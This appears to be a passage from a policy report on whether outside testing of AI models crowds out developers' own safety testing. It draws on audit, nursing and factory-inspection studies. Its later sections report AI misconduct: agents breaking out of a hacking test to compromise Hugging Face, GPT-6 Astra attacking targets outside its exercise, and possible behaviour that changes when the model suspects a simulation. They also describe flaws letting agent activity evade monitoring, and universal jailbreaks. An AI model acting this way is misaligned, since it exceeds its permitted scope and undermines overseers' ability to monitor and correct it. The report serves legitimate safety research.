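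*Frontier AI Auditing* takes much the same view about AI, warning that giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. It finds the case for a shield strongest when customers deliberately misuse a model in ways the developer could not have prevented even by following best practice. In the formula, such a shield would do little to weaken the incentive to test, since it removes liability for harm that more testing would not have prevented.

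A safe harbour could also depend on the developer's own testing. Suppose the developer gets the reduction in L only if it keeps its own miss rate at 10%. Its testing and expected losses would then total 0.53, compared with 0.59 if it turned down the offer and still faced the outside test. It would accept, and only 5% of flaws would reach the public. But nobody can observe a miss rate directly, so a regulator would have to judge it from staff time, test designs or flaws planted in a model for the developer to find.

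The term can also mean legal protection for the testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators, who might otherwise fear lawsuits for probing a company's model. This kind doesn't change L and probably raises q, because more outsiders will be willing to test models.

### Learning from outside testers

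Outside testers can also make it cheaper or easier for the developer to find flaws itself, most obviously by sharing knowledge that companies cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) said that some questions about national security are classified, so only certain governments can test for them effectively. A developer may have excellent biologists who do not know which steps in making a weapon have defeated real attackers. If officials can tell them even roughly where to look, the company's own tests will improve.

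Outside testers can also pass on their methods. AISI has published Inspect, the software it uses to write and run its tests, so developers can use it instead of building their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor that works with several companies can tell one what has worked at another. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models internally and also gave external partners access. It reported in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the outside work had produced insights it would have struggled to get by other means, though this does not establish that the company then tested more.

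In the calculation, better methods lower k. If they halve it when D is 4 and there is no safe harbour, the developer misses 7.1% of flaws and spends 43% less on testing than when no outsider tested, when it missed 10%. This is crowding out, but fewer flaws reach the public, as in the earlier example with steeper costs.

Anthropic also proposed a division of labour that would build on developers' own tests. Companies would first run fast, automated tests for many dangers, accepting false alarms to avoid missing anything. If those tests raised concerns, a more thorough test would follow, probably led by human experts. Outside testers would depend on the company's first stage, so they would easily notice if the company dropped it. But the experts might never examine a danger that the first stage missed.

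Outsiders cannot share everything, because a developer that knows exactly which questions they will ask can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that companies promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. Sharing general software and descriptions of threats is less likely to enable this kind of training than sharing a test with its answers.

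### Outside findings in internal disputes

A company's safety team may want to test for another month when its managers want to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or approve a model too early to meet a deadline. It argues that an independent audit can separate the safety judgment from commercial interests, and that outsiders can challenge groupthink, in which colleagues keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. When an outsider finds a problem that managers had dismissed, the safety researcher who raised it may find it easier to get more staff or computing power.

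The effect of outside testing depends partly on who receives the findings. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), an outside reviewer can notice where a company has unknowingly broken its own safety framework, and would generally send a detailed report to the board and senior management. A finding that goes only to engineers who already shared the concern gives them little new leverage.

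These arguments come from people who favour outside reviews, not from safety staff describing disputes they won. But managers in a hurry could also use a clean result from an outsider to overrule their own safety team, even if the outsider had only a few days to look. Outside tests therefore help the safety team most when they find a problem.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A developer that finds a flaw may have to delay its launch or disclose the problem to a regulator, which the calculations so far have left out. If this costs F, the value of detection becomes p[L + q(D − L) − F]. If F is 8, and L is 10 and p is 0.2 as before, detection is worth 0.4 without outside testing, so the developer has a weak reason to look for flaws. With an outside tester at q = 0.5 and D = 4, the value falls to −0.2, and the developer would rather not know about the flaw.

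For that to happen, the developer must lose less when an outsider finds the flaw than when it finds the flaw itself. This could happen if the law made companies publish their own findings while the institute kept its findings private. If D were 15, finding the flaw would be worth 0.9, and the developer would want to look for it despite what it would lose by disclosing it.

Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019), in *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, study a similar temptation. A buyer that discovers a violation at a supplier must either pay to correct it or drop the supplier, and both are expensive. Under some conditions, the buyer does best to stop auditing before it has checked all its suppliers. In AI, *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, and that major companies may therefore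 invest too little in detecting hidden dangerous abilities.

A safe harbour may strengthen this temptation. If a developer would lose its legal protection by finding a problem that the official test had missed, it might run that test carefully and look at nothing else.

### When more auditing leads to more hiding

A developer that does know about a problem may hide it. Plambeck and Taylor's *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* models a factory owner who can spend money on making the factory safe or on deceiving the buyer's auditor. A press release on Newswise gives examples of such deception, including hidden wastewater pipes and software that produces two sets of reports.

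Let a be the chance that the audit detects an unsafe factory if the owner hides nothing, and h the chance that hiding succeeds. The audit catches an unsafe factory with probability a(1 − h). If it does, the owner loses the contract, which is worth D. Otherwise the owner keeps it but bears an expected loss L from accidents. Making the factory safe is therefore worth L + a(1 − h)(D − L) to the owner. This is the exposure-cost formula with q replaced by a(1 − h).

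A developer has a reason to hide a flaw from outside testers only if it would lose more from their finding the flaw (D) than from releasing it (L). Outside testing leads a developer to test more under exactly the same condition, so the developers that should respond by testing more are also those with a reason to deceive the testers.

A better audit makes both safety and hiding more valuable to the owner. If the owner responds mainly by hiding the danger, making the factory safe is worth less, because the auditor would probably miss the danger anyway. The table below applies the factory model to an AI developer with L = 1 and D = 10, again with invented numbers. Making the AI safe with probability r costs the developer 5r², and hiding danger with probability h of success costs 3h².

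| Audit detects a danger if nothing is hidden | Model is safe | Hiding would succeed | Unsafe model gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | – | 90% |
| 30% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| 50% | 32% | 51% | 51% |
| 70% | 20% | 84% | 71% |

Improving the audit helps at first. But once the audit can detect half of the dangers, improving it further makes the developer less careful, and more unsafe models reach the public. In general, more auditing backfires when (1 − h)C″(h) is less than C′(h), where h is the chance that hiding succeeds, C′ is the cost of a little more hiding, and C″ is how fast that cost rises. With the costs in this example, that happens once h exceeds one half. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* gives a simple sufficient condition, which is that hiding is likely to succeed, and says that anecdotal evidence suggests the problem is common in supply chains or becoming so.

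Raising the exposure cost, D, can also make the model less likely to be safe. With the 70% audit in the table, raising D from 8 to 10 lowers the chance that the model is safe from 32% to 20%, because the developer has more to gain from hiding. For the same reason, Plambeck and Taylor find that publicising bad audit reports can make suppliers less careful, while paying them less can make them more careful. A buyer may do better by committing in advance to fewer audits.

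How far this applies to AI depends on what the outsider checks. A company would find it hard to hide a model's hacking ability from a tester who has enough time with the version without safeguards. It could more easily hide a worrying internal result, or give the tester a different version from the one the public will get. Auditors who rely on what the company tells them are exposed to this kind of deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of audit and says the top two are not yet feasible, although only the highest could rule out significant deception. For example, a company could switch off a safety feature after the audit, and the auditor might not notice.

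Better access for auditors makes hiding less likely to succeed, so an audit that would have backfired can instead make the developer more careful. Surprise may also help. *Audit Evasion*, a later paper that models an audited company that can also make an audit less effective, recommends random audits in many cases. Outside tests of AI models rarely surprise the developer because they are timed around its launch date.

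## What happened in other fields when a second checker was added?

Auditors, nurses and factory inspectors worked with second checkers long before AI developers did. The models of free-riding and exposure cost describe what a calculating checker would do, while studies from these fields record what people and companies did. Some researchers measured effort, such as the seconds a person spent on an image. Others measured detection, the share of errors that a checker found. Many measured only outcomes, such as injuries or pollution. Crowding out is a fall in effort, so a study that counts injuries can show that inspections made a factory safer without showing whether the factory inspected itself more or less.

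### Two audit firms and one opinion

In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company's accounts and sign one opinion. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, show in a theoretical model that pairing a big firm with a small one can make the audit worse, because free-riding can leave the two firms with less precise evidence than a single audit would have produced. In Varian's model, by contrast, adding a second party never lowers the total if both choose at the same time.

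*Mandated joint audits* (2026) looked at real audits and reached a more favourable result. Joint audits cost more, and the paper's tests suggest that the higher fees paid for extra work. Quality also seemed better, because auditors more readily issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Both measures are indirect, since fees are a proxy for hours worked and auditors who issue more warnings may be more cautious without being more accurate. Total work could also have risen even if the second auditor partly crowded out the first.

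Denmark dropped its joint-audit rule in 2005. One argument for doing so was that managers could play one auditor off against the other. France has long required two auditors, yet large French companies appear to adjust their reported profits about as much as large companies elsewhere in Europe.

### A second nurse at the bedside

For decades, children's hospitals have asked a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They recorded how long the checks took, which doses went wrong and how much harm each error could have done.

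Nurses almost always did the double-checks that hospital rules required, but the second nurse rarely worked out the dose independently. Usually, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer and only had to agree. Westbrook and colleagues found that these "primed" checks led to no fewer errors, and no less serious ones, than a check by one nurse. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

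Free-riding could explain this result: each nurse may have taken less care because the other was there. Or both may have tried as hard as ever, but the second tended to see what the first had reported. The number of errors would look the same either way. The difference matters for AI testing because AISI asks developers for their internal results. If, before starting their own tests, its testers learn that a company found no hacking risk, they may miss the same danger even if they try just as hard.

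Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, highlighted another result in its summary of the study. Errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did a double-check that the rules did not require. Nurses who choose to do an extra check may be more careful in general, or may have had a quieter shift, so the checks themselves may not have caused the difference. Westbrook and colleagues observed the nurses and did not assign them to a type of check.

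Second checks also fail under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had 29 chances to catch an error before the drug reached the simulated patient and caught none. In 14 of these cases, they went over the incorrect step together and did not notice the error.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older, more encouraging comparison, which found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. If the checks took as long as those Westbrook and colleagues timed, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking.

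A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether two checks produce fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether nurses checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a hospital record of two nurses completing a check does not mean that the second one thought about it separately.

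### Looking harder or less hard in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can measure how much effort each person puts into checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments, including one of Cymek's own from 2018, in which people monitored an automated chemical plant and could verify the system's decisions. They worked either alone or at the same time as a partner, and those with a partner verified fewer decisions. In one experiment the crowding out was complete, as two people together covered about as many decisions as one person did alone.

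In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people worked one after the other, as a developer and an outside tester usually do. Participants searched images that resembled breast X-rays for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. They had to move a small window over each blurred image to sharpen it, which let Cymek record how long they looked and how much they uncovered. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

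In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Cymek told the teams that only their joint result would count, so an individual could slack without anyone noticing. There was no sign that anyone did, as team members spent about as long on each image as people working alone and uncovered about as much of it.

In the second experiment, which had 57 participants, Cymek scripted the marks that the second inspector saw and that supposedly came from the first. The marks showed every E correctly for the first three-quarters of the task, then disappeared, though nine Es remained.

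| Second inspector's view | Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden | Targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible | Targets found, out of 9 (last quarter) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks visible | Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |

With the marks hidden, the pair found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people would be expected to find about 64% if each searched as well as someone working alone and their misses were unrelated, so the second inspection added at least as much as expected.

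When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Much of the gap may be because first inspectors worked harder than usual, although the difference between them and people working alone also fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek's explanation is that first inspectors knew a partner would see and judge their work. A developer that must give AISI its internal results is in a similar position.

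Second inspectors who could see the marks also agreed slightly less than first inspectors that they had tried as hard as they would have alone. Their ratings averaged 5.2 out of 7, compared with 6.1, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of these inspectors may have known that they were relying on their partner, whereas Darley and Latané's bystanders denied that other people had affected them.

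Seeing a partner's results had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Cymek and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. Those who could see the results of a nearly perfect partner checked less and less, and missed more defects than people working alone. Participants kept up their effort when the partner's results were hidden. Cymek thinks the heavier workload may explain why people cut back more than in the 2024 experiments. If so, a developer's testers would be most tempted to rely on outside testers when they are busiest, which is probably just before a launch.

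A partner's actual record seems to matter more than a good reputation. In one experiment that Cymek reviews, people who checked a document after somebody else spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. In another, researchers told some participants that the first inspector of a copper part was highly experienced, although that inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. These participants searched as successfully as the others. A developer might start to rely on an institute after several accurate tests, and become more careful again when it learns what the institute missed.

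*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) replaced the human partner with a robot arm. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the rest believed the robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but the robot then left five defects unmarked. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

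The students working after the robot looked for just as long and uncovered just as much of each board. They also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students looked at the defects without taking them in. Someone who measured only the time they spent would have concluded that the robot had no effect on their effort. A company's testers could likewise become less attentive without any change in its testing budget.

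Even so, the robot and the person did better together. The robot supposedly found 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, both missed an average of 1.7 defects per session, or 1.8% of the total. People working alone missed about 20%. Had the students stayed as alert as people working alone, the joint miss rate would have been 0.8%.

People missed 15% of the five unmarked defects when they worked alone and 34% when they checked after the robot. If people's attention drops that much, a first checker improves the joint result only if it finds more than about 55% of the defects. But if the robot had found fewer than that, people would probably have trusted it less and looked more carefully.

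### Factories that promised to check themselves

A factory may have to pay a fine when an inspector spots an error, so it has a reason to find the problem first, whereas a nurse loses little when a colleague spots one. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these sites had promised regulators to police themselves, and Short and Toffel asked when that promise led to better compliance.

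Sites that regulators watched closely were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Threats had less effect than close watching, according to *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine article about the research. This supports crowding in, since sites under more outside inspection policed themselves more effectively. The weaker effect of threats also fits Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, in which people did less for someone who imposed a minimum on them.

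Regulators did not choose at random which sites to watch, though. They may have watched some sites more closely for reasons that also made those sites more likely to improve. Short and Toffel measured compliance, not the hours that sites spent on their own checks. They also found that sites with poor records were much less likely to follow through, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

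*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion paper by Toffel and Short, found substitution in the opposite direction. Sites that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, and regulators then inspected them less. At sites with clean records, this was a sensible way to free inspectors for other work. At sites with worse records, the researchers found no evidence of either change. Outside testers could likewise test an AI developer less because it appears to do a lot of testing itself. This would reduce total scrutiny, even though it would not crowd out the developer's own.

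Companies do not usually publish their self-audits, so researchers often study what the audits lead companies to disclose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers fines for companies that find a violation, report it promptly and fix it. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if a systematic self-audit uncovered it, and cuts that part by 75% if the company found it some other way. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm. Critics objected that the policy was only a guideline, so a company could not hold the agency to it.

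Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed ones were typically minor. Companies may have looked mainly for small problems, or found large ones and kept quiet. Both would fit the earlier argument that a developer may prefer not to know about a flaw that would be expensive to disclose.

Some researchers have measured self-audits directly to see whether they improve compliance. Their results differ, perhaps because some studied air pollution over a short period and others studied hazardous waste over a longer one. Whether inspections make companies audit themselves more is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for crowding out.

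### Inspections assigned at random

Inspected workplaces often differ from uninspected ones before any inspector arrives. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which describes a randomised study of American workplace inspections, warns that non-randomised comparisons of the two can therefore be highly inaccurate. Comparisons of tested and untested AI models have the same problem, because developers mostly control outsiders' access.

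California's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which made a fair comparison possible. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell 9.4% and their cost fell 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. A review by the US Department of Labor notes that the study compared changes over time in the two groups, so a workplace that had always been safer would not have distorted the result.

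The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, not counting injured workers' lost wages.

Random selection makes this the best evidence here that an outside inspection causes an improvement. But an employer can reduce injuries by repairing the machine the inspector pointed out, by starting its own regular safety checks, or both, and only the safety checks would be crowding in. Similarly, a developer that fixes the weaknesses AISI reports but runs no new tests of its own would have a safer model and no more internal scrutiny than before.

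Employers also bear part of the cost of injuries, for example through compensation payments, so they already had a reason to prevent them. Inspections still helped, so any harm from employers relying on inspectors to find hazards was smaller than the benefit.

### Auditors that the factory did not choose

An outside check gives a company little reason to improve if the checker reports whatever the company wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On average, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost about 40,000, so many auditors were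 evidently not taking all the required measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 audit-eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to new rules in 2009 and 2010. Under these rules, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

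Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). The engineers found on repeat visits that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported a plant as within the limit in about 29% of readings.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules than at the others. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. That timing is some evidence that the pay had its own effect, but it is weaker than the evidence for the whole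 package because the researchers did not introduce the pay at random. They introduced the other changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. For one common measure of water pollution, this would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, which helps to explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed even though pollution fell.

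Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of plants. A few extreme readings also account for part of the average reduction. Capping them shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were real.

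The new rules raised two probabilities from the earlier calculation, the chance that an outsider would detect a problem and the chance that the regulator would hear of it. The pollution mostly harmed a plant's neighbours, but the regulator could shut the plant down, so the exposure-cost model correctly predicts that the plants would take more care.

The experiment measured how accurate the outside auditors were and how much the plants polluted, but not how often plants tested their own emissions, so it doesn't directly show whether outside checks crowd out self-monitoring. A plant could have installed better equipment without monitoring itself any more closely. All the plants also already had auditors, so the experiment shows what happens when outside auditors become more honest, not what happens when outside auditing is introduced.

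### Which of these cases resemble AI testing?

The table ranks the studies of actual checkers by how closely they match AI testing, which the first row describes.

| Study | Unequal parties? | Loss if caught? | Independent check? | Effort visible to the other party? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing, for comparison | Yes | Some | Partly | Little | – |
| Short and Toffel, self-policing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Compliance |
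| Levine and colleagues, random inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Injuries and their cost |
| Duflo and colleagues, pollution audits | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the new rules | Little | Auditors' accuracy, pollution |
| *Mandated joint audits* | Sometimes | Shared | Partly | Partly | Fees, going-concern opinions |
| Cymek and colleagues, robot | Yes | No | No | Results only | Effort, detection |
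| Cymek, marks hidden | No | No | Yes | No | Effort, detection |
| Cymek, marks visible | No | No | No | Results only | Effort, detection |
| Westbrook and colleagues, medicines | No | Little | Rarely | Yes | Time, errors |

The three studies most like AI testing did not measure effort. In all three, companies did better when outsiders watched them more closely or reported on them more honestly, although sites with poor records often failed to keep their promises. If free-riding occurred, it was too weak to cancel the benefit. But in each case a regulator could punish companies for what outsiders found. AISI cannot punish developers, so its tests may put less pressure on them than the Gujarat audits put on factories.

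The laboratory studies did measure effort, and they found that people cut back in fewer situations than the free-riding models predict. When people worked one after the other, they did not do less just because they knew somebody else would also check. They did less mainly when they could see the other checker's answers and those answers had nearly always been right. Even then, two checkers usually found more than one checker did. The exceptions were people monitoring the chemical plant at the same time, who could cancel out the benefit of having a partner, and nurses doing primed checks.

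Before a release, the developer normally tests first, like Cymek's first inspectors, who did not reduce their effort. By the time it starts work on its next model, it has received the outsider's report and knows how good the outsider's answers were, like the students who worked after the robot. If these experiments are a guide, a developer is more likely to cut its own tests gradually, over several models that an outsider has tested well, than in the weeks before a single launch.

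## What have outside tests of AI models added so far?

Outside testers have found flaws in AI models and products that the developers had missed, and developers have fixed some of them within a day. These discoveries and fixes do not show how hard the developers had been looking, because even a company that tests thoroughly misses some flaws, as does one that has cut its testing in the expectation that outsiders will look.

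When an outside tester finds a flaw in a model, that is only weak evidence that the developer has cut back its own testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts with 20 flaws. A careful developer has a 10% chance of missing each one, and a developer that has cut back has a 30% chance. The outsider then has a 50% chance of catching each flaw the developer missed. The outsider will find at least one flaw in 64% of the careful developers' models and in 96% of the others'. Someone who initially thought both kinds of developer equally likely should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a cutback only from 50% to 60% after the outsider finds something.

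If an outside tester who is good at finding flaws finds none, the chance that the developer was careful rises from 50% to 90%. A tester who catches just 5% of the remaining flaws will usually find nothing whether or not the developer was careful, so finding nothing raises the chance only to 55%.

Even if a developer has cut back its own scrutiny, the cause may be something other than outside testing, such as a rush to launch. To detect crowding out, we need to know what the developer was doing before outside testing began and what it did afterwards.

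### Flaws in OpenAI's products

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and acts on them for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped CAISI's experts understand how the product worked before they attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement.

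CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and changed their minds only after further analysis. A diligent company could easily have overlooked flaws like these. The quick repair shows that OpenAI had engineers ready to act on a report, but not whether they were searching for such flaws themselves.

OpenAI's test plans from before CAISI's involvement would help settle this by showing whether the company had assigned staff to attack the agent in similar ways, and whether it dropped that work once CAISI agreed to help. OpenAI described the project as a new kind of collaboration that built on its internal testing, so it had little experience of CAISI finding such flaws to rely on. Its test plans for later agents would be more revealing, because by then it knew that CAISI could find them.

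AISI has worked with OpenAI over a longer period. In May 2025 it began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, covering ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met roughly weekly, and AISI could test special configurations of the safeguards to look for weaknesses. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes strengthened its safeguards. AISI has a similar voluntary collaboration with Anthropic.

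When two teams meet every week, both may have contributed to a finding. The developer can also plan its own tests around what the outside team is about to do. Weekly records of what OpenAI's red-teamers tried would show whether they did less in the areas AISI covered and, if so, whether they moved that effort to other areas or dropped it.

AISI's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

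These figures are evidence against the idea that developers neglected their safeguards once AISI began attacking them, but they do not measure developers' own scrutiny. AISI's advice may have produced some of the improvement, and a company can build stronger safeguards without spending more time looking for weaknesses.

### One tester inside Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes Rein's work as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. In such an assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems,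 staff and documents.

Rein found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR (2026). Some agent activity could escape monitoring, and the AI monitors could be misled. Anthropic fixed one gap in coverage within 24 hours of his finding it, and later patched some of the other flaws. Rein also found that an agent could sometimes obtain a small amount of unmonitored computing power. Anthropic was already working on security changes that he expected to make this unlikely.

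None of the flaws seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, though not all. He published more details in May through METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

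Much of Rein's confidence came from the agents' limited knowledge of the monitoring. In one test, he asked models to sort 16 good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, while a human researcher scored about 90% on a sample of 12. The same flaws could be much more dangerous with a more capable model, or with one that had learned how the monitoring worked.

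Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had tested its monitors too little. Rein thought many of the flaws were easy to guess, and he found one of the most serious with almost no trial and error. He suspected that 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. However, Anthropic had already analysed these systems in its sabotage report and was fixing at least one weakness.

Even if Anthropic had tested too little, it is unlikely to have been relying on outsiders, because no outsider had done this kind of assessment before. It would be most useful to know how many staff-days Anthropic spent attacking its own monitors before Rein's visit and how many afterwards. A drop would not necessarily mean less testing, because Rein left the company with records of covert attacks and a small set of test questions, which could let its staff do the same testing in less time.

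### Outsiders called in after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work could help explain the attack but came too late to prevent it.

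The attack revealed a failure in OpenAI's own scrutiny, but the cause of that failure is less clear. OpenAI had taken part in METR's pilot review that spring. However, Charnock and colleagues say that recent incidents exposed weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment before those systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny. If that was true of OpenAI's containment, the company had little outside testing of it to rely on.

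Outside testing could still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI might have moved security staff from containment to supporting outside tests of its models, or managers might have treated METR's spring review as a check on containment. Staffing records and minutes of internal safety reviews from before July would show whether either happened.

After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing and developed new tests of whether its models stay within their permitted limits, so its own scrutiny increased in at least one area. The most likely cause is the attack itself, which Hugging Face had disclosed publicly. That fits the earlier argument about the consequences of exposure, but it does not show that the investigators' visit made OpenAI test more.

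### Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within limits

One of OpenAI's new tests gave models very difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but warns that one test with no attacks is limited evidence about other tasks.

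AISI developed a different test for the same weakness, based on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects, whose code anyone can inspect and help to write. AISI had found one of these cases in its own testing. The test gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system.

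AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the filters that block hacking switched off. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports higher rates from that account, which are given below. The Astra figures may differ because they come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so the comparison between models is more useful than either figure alone.

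| Test | Attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, forbidden target placed in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI, simulated open-source projects outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's test suggested that Astra was much safer than the older model, while AISI's suggested that it was more dangerous. Both could be right, because a model may behave safely in one situation and dangerously in another. Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had concluded that nothing was real, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in public use. AISI called this the main limitation of its test.

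This is the clearest case of an ordinary blind spot. OpenAI had just built several tests for models that exceed their limits, so it had not stopped looking for them. But it may have planned a test like AISI's and dropped it after learning that AISI would run one. Its planning documents from the weeks before release would show whether it did.

OpenAI published AISI's finding in the system card when it released Astra on 3 September. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards, which were off during the test, are designed to block such attacks. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, but said it developed this system from its experience using Astra internally. The safeguards and monitoring may stop an attack without removing the model's tendency to attempt one.

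### When outsiders found little or the developer got there first

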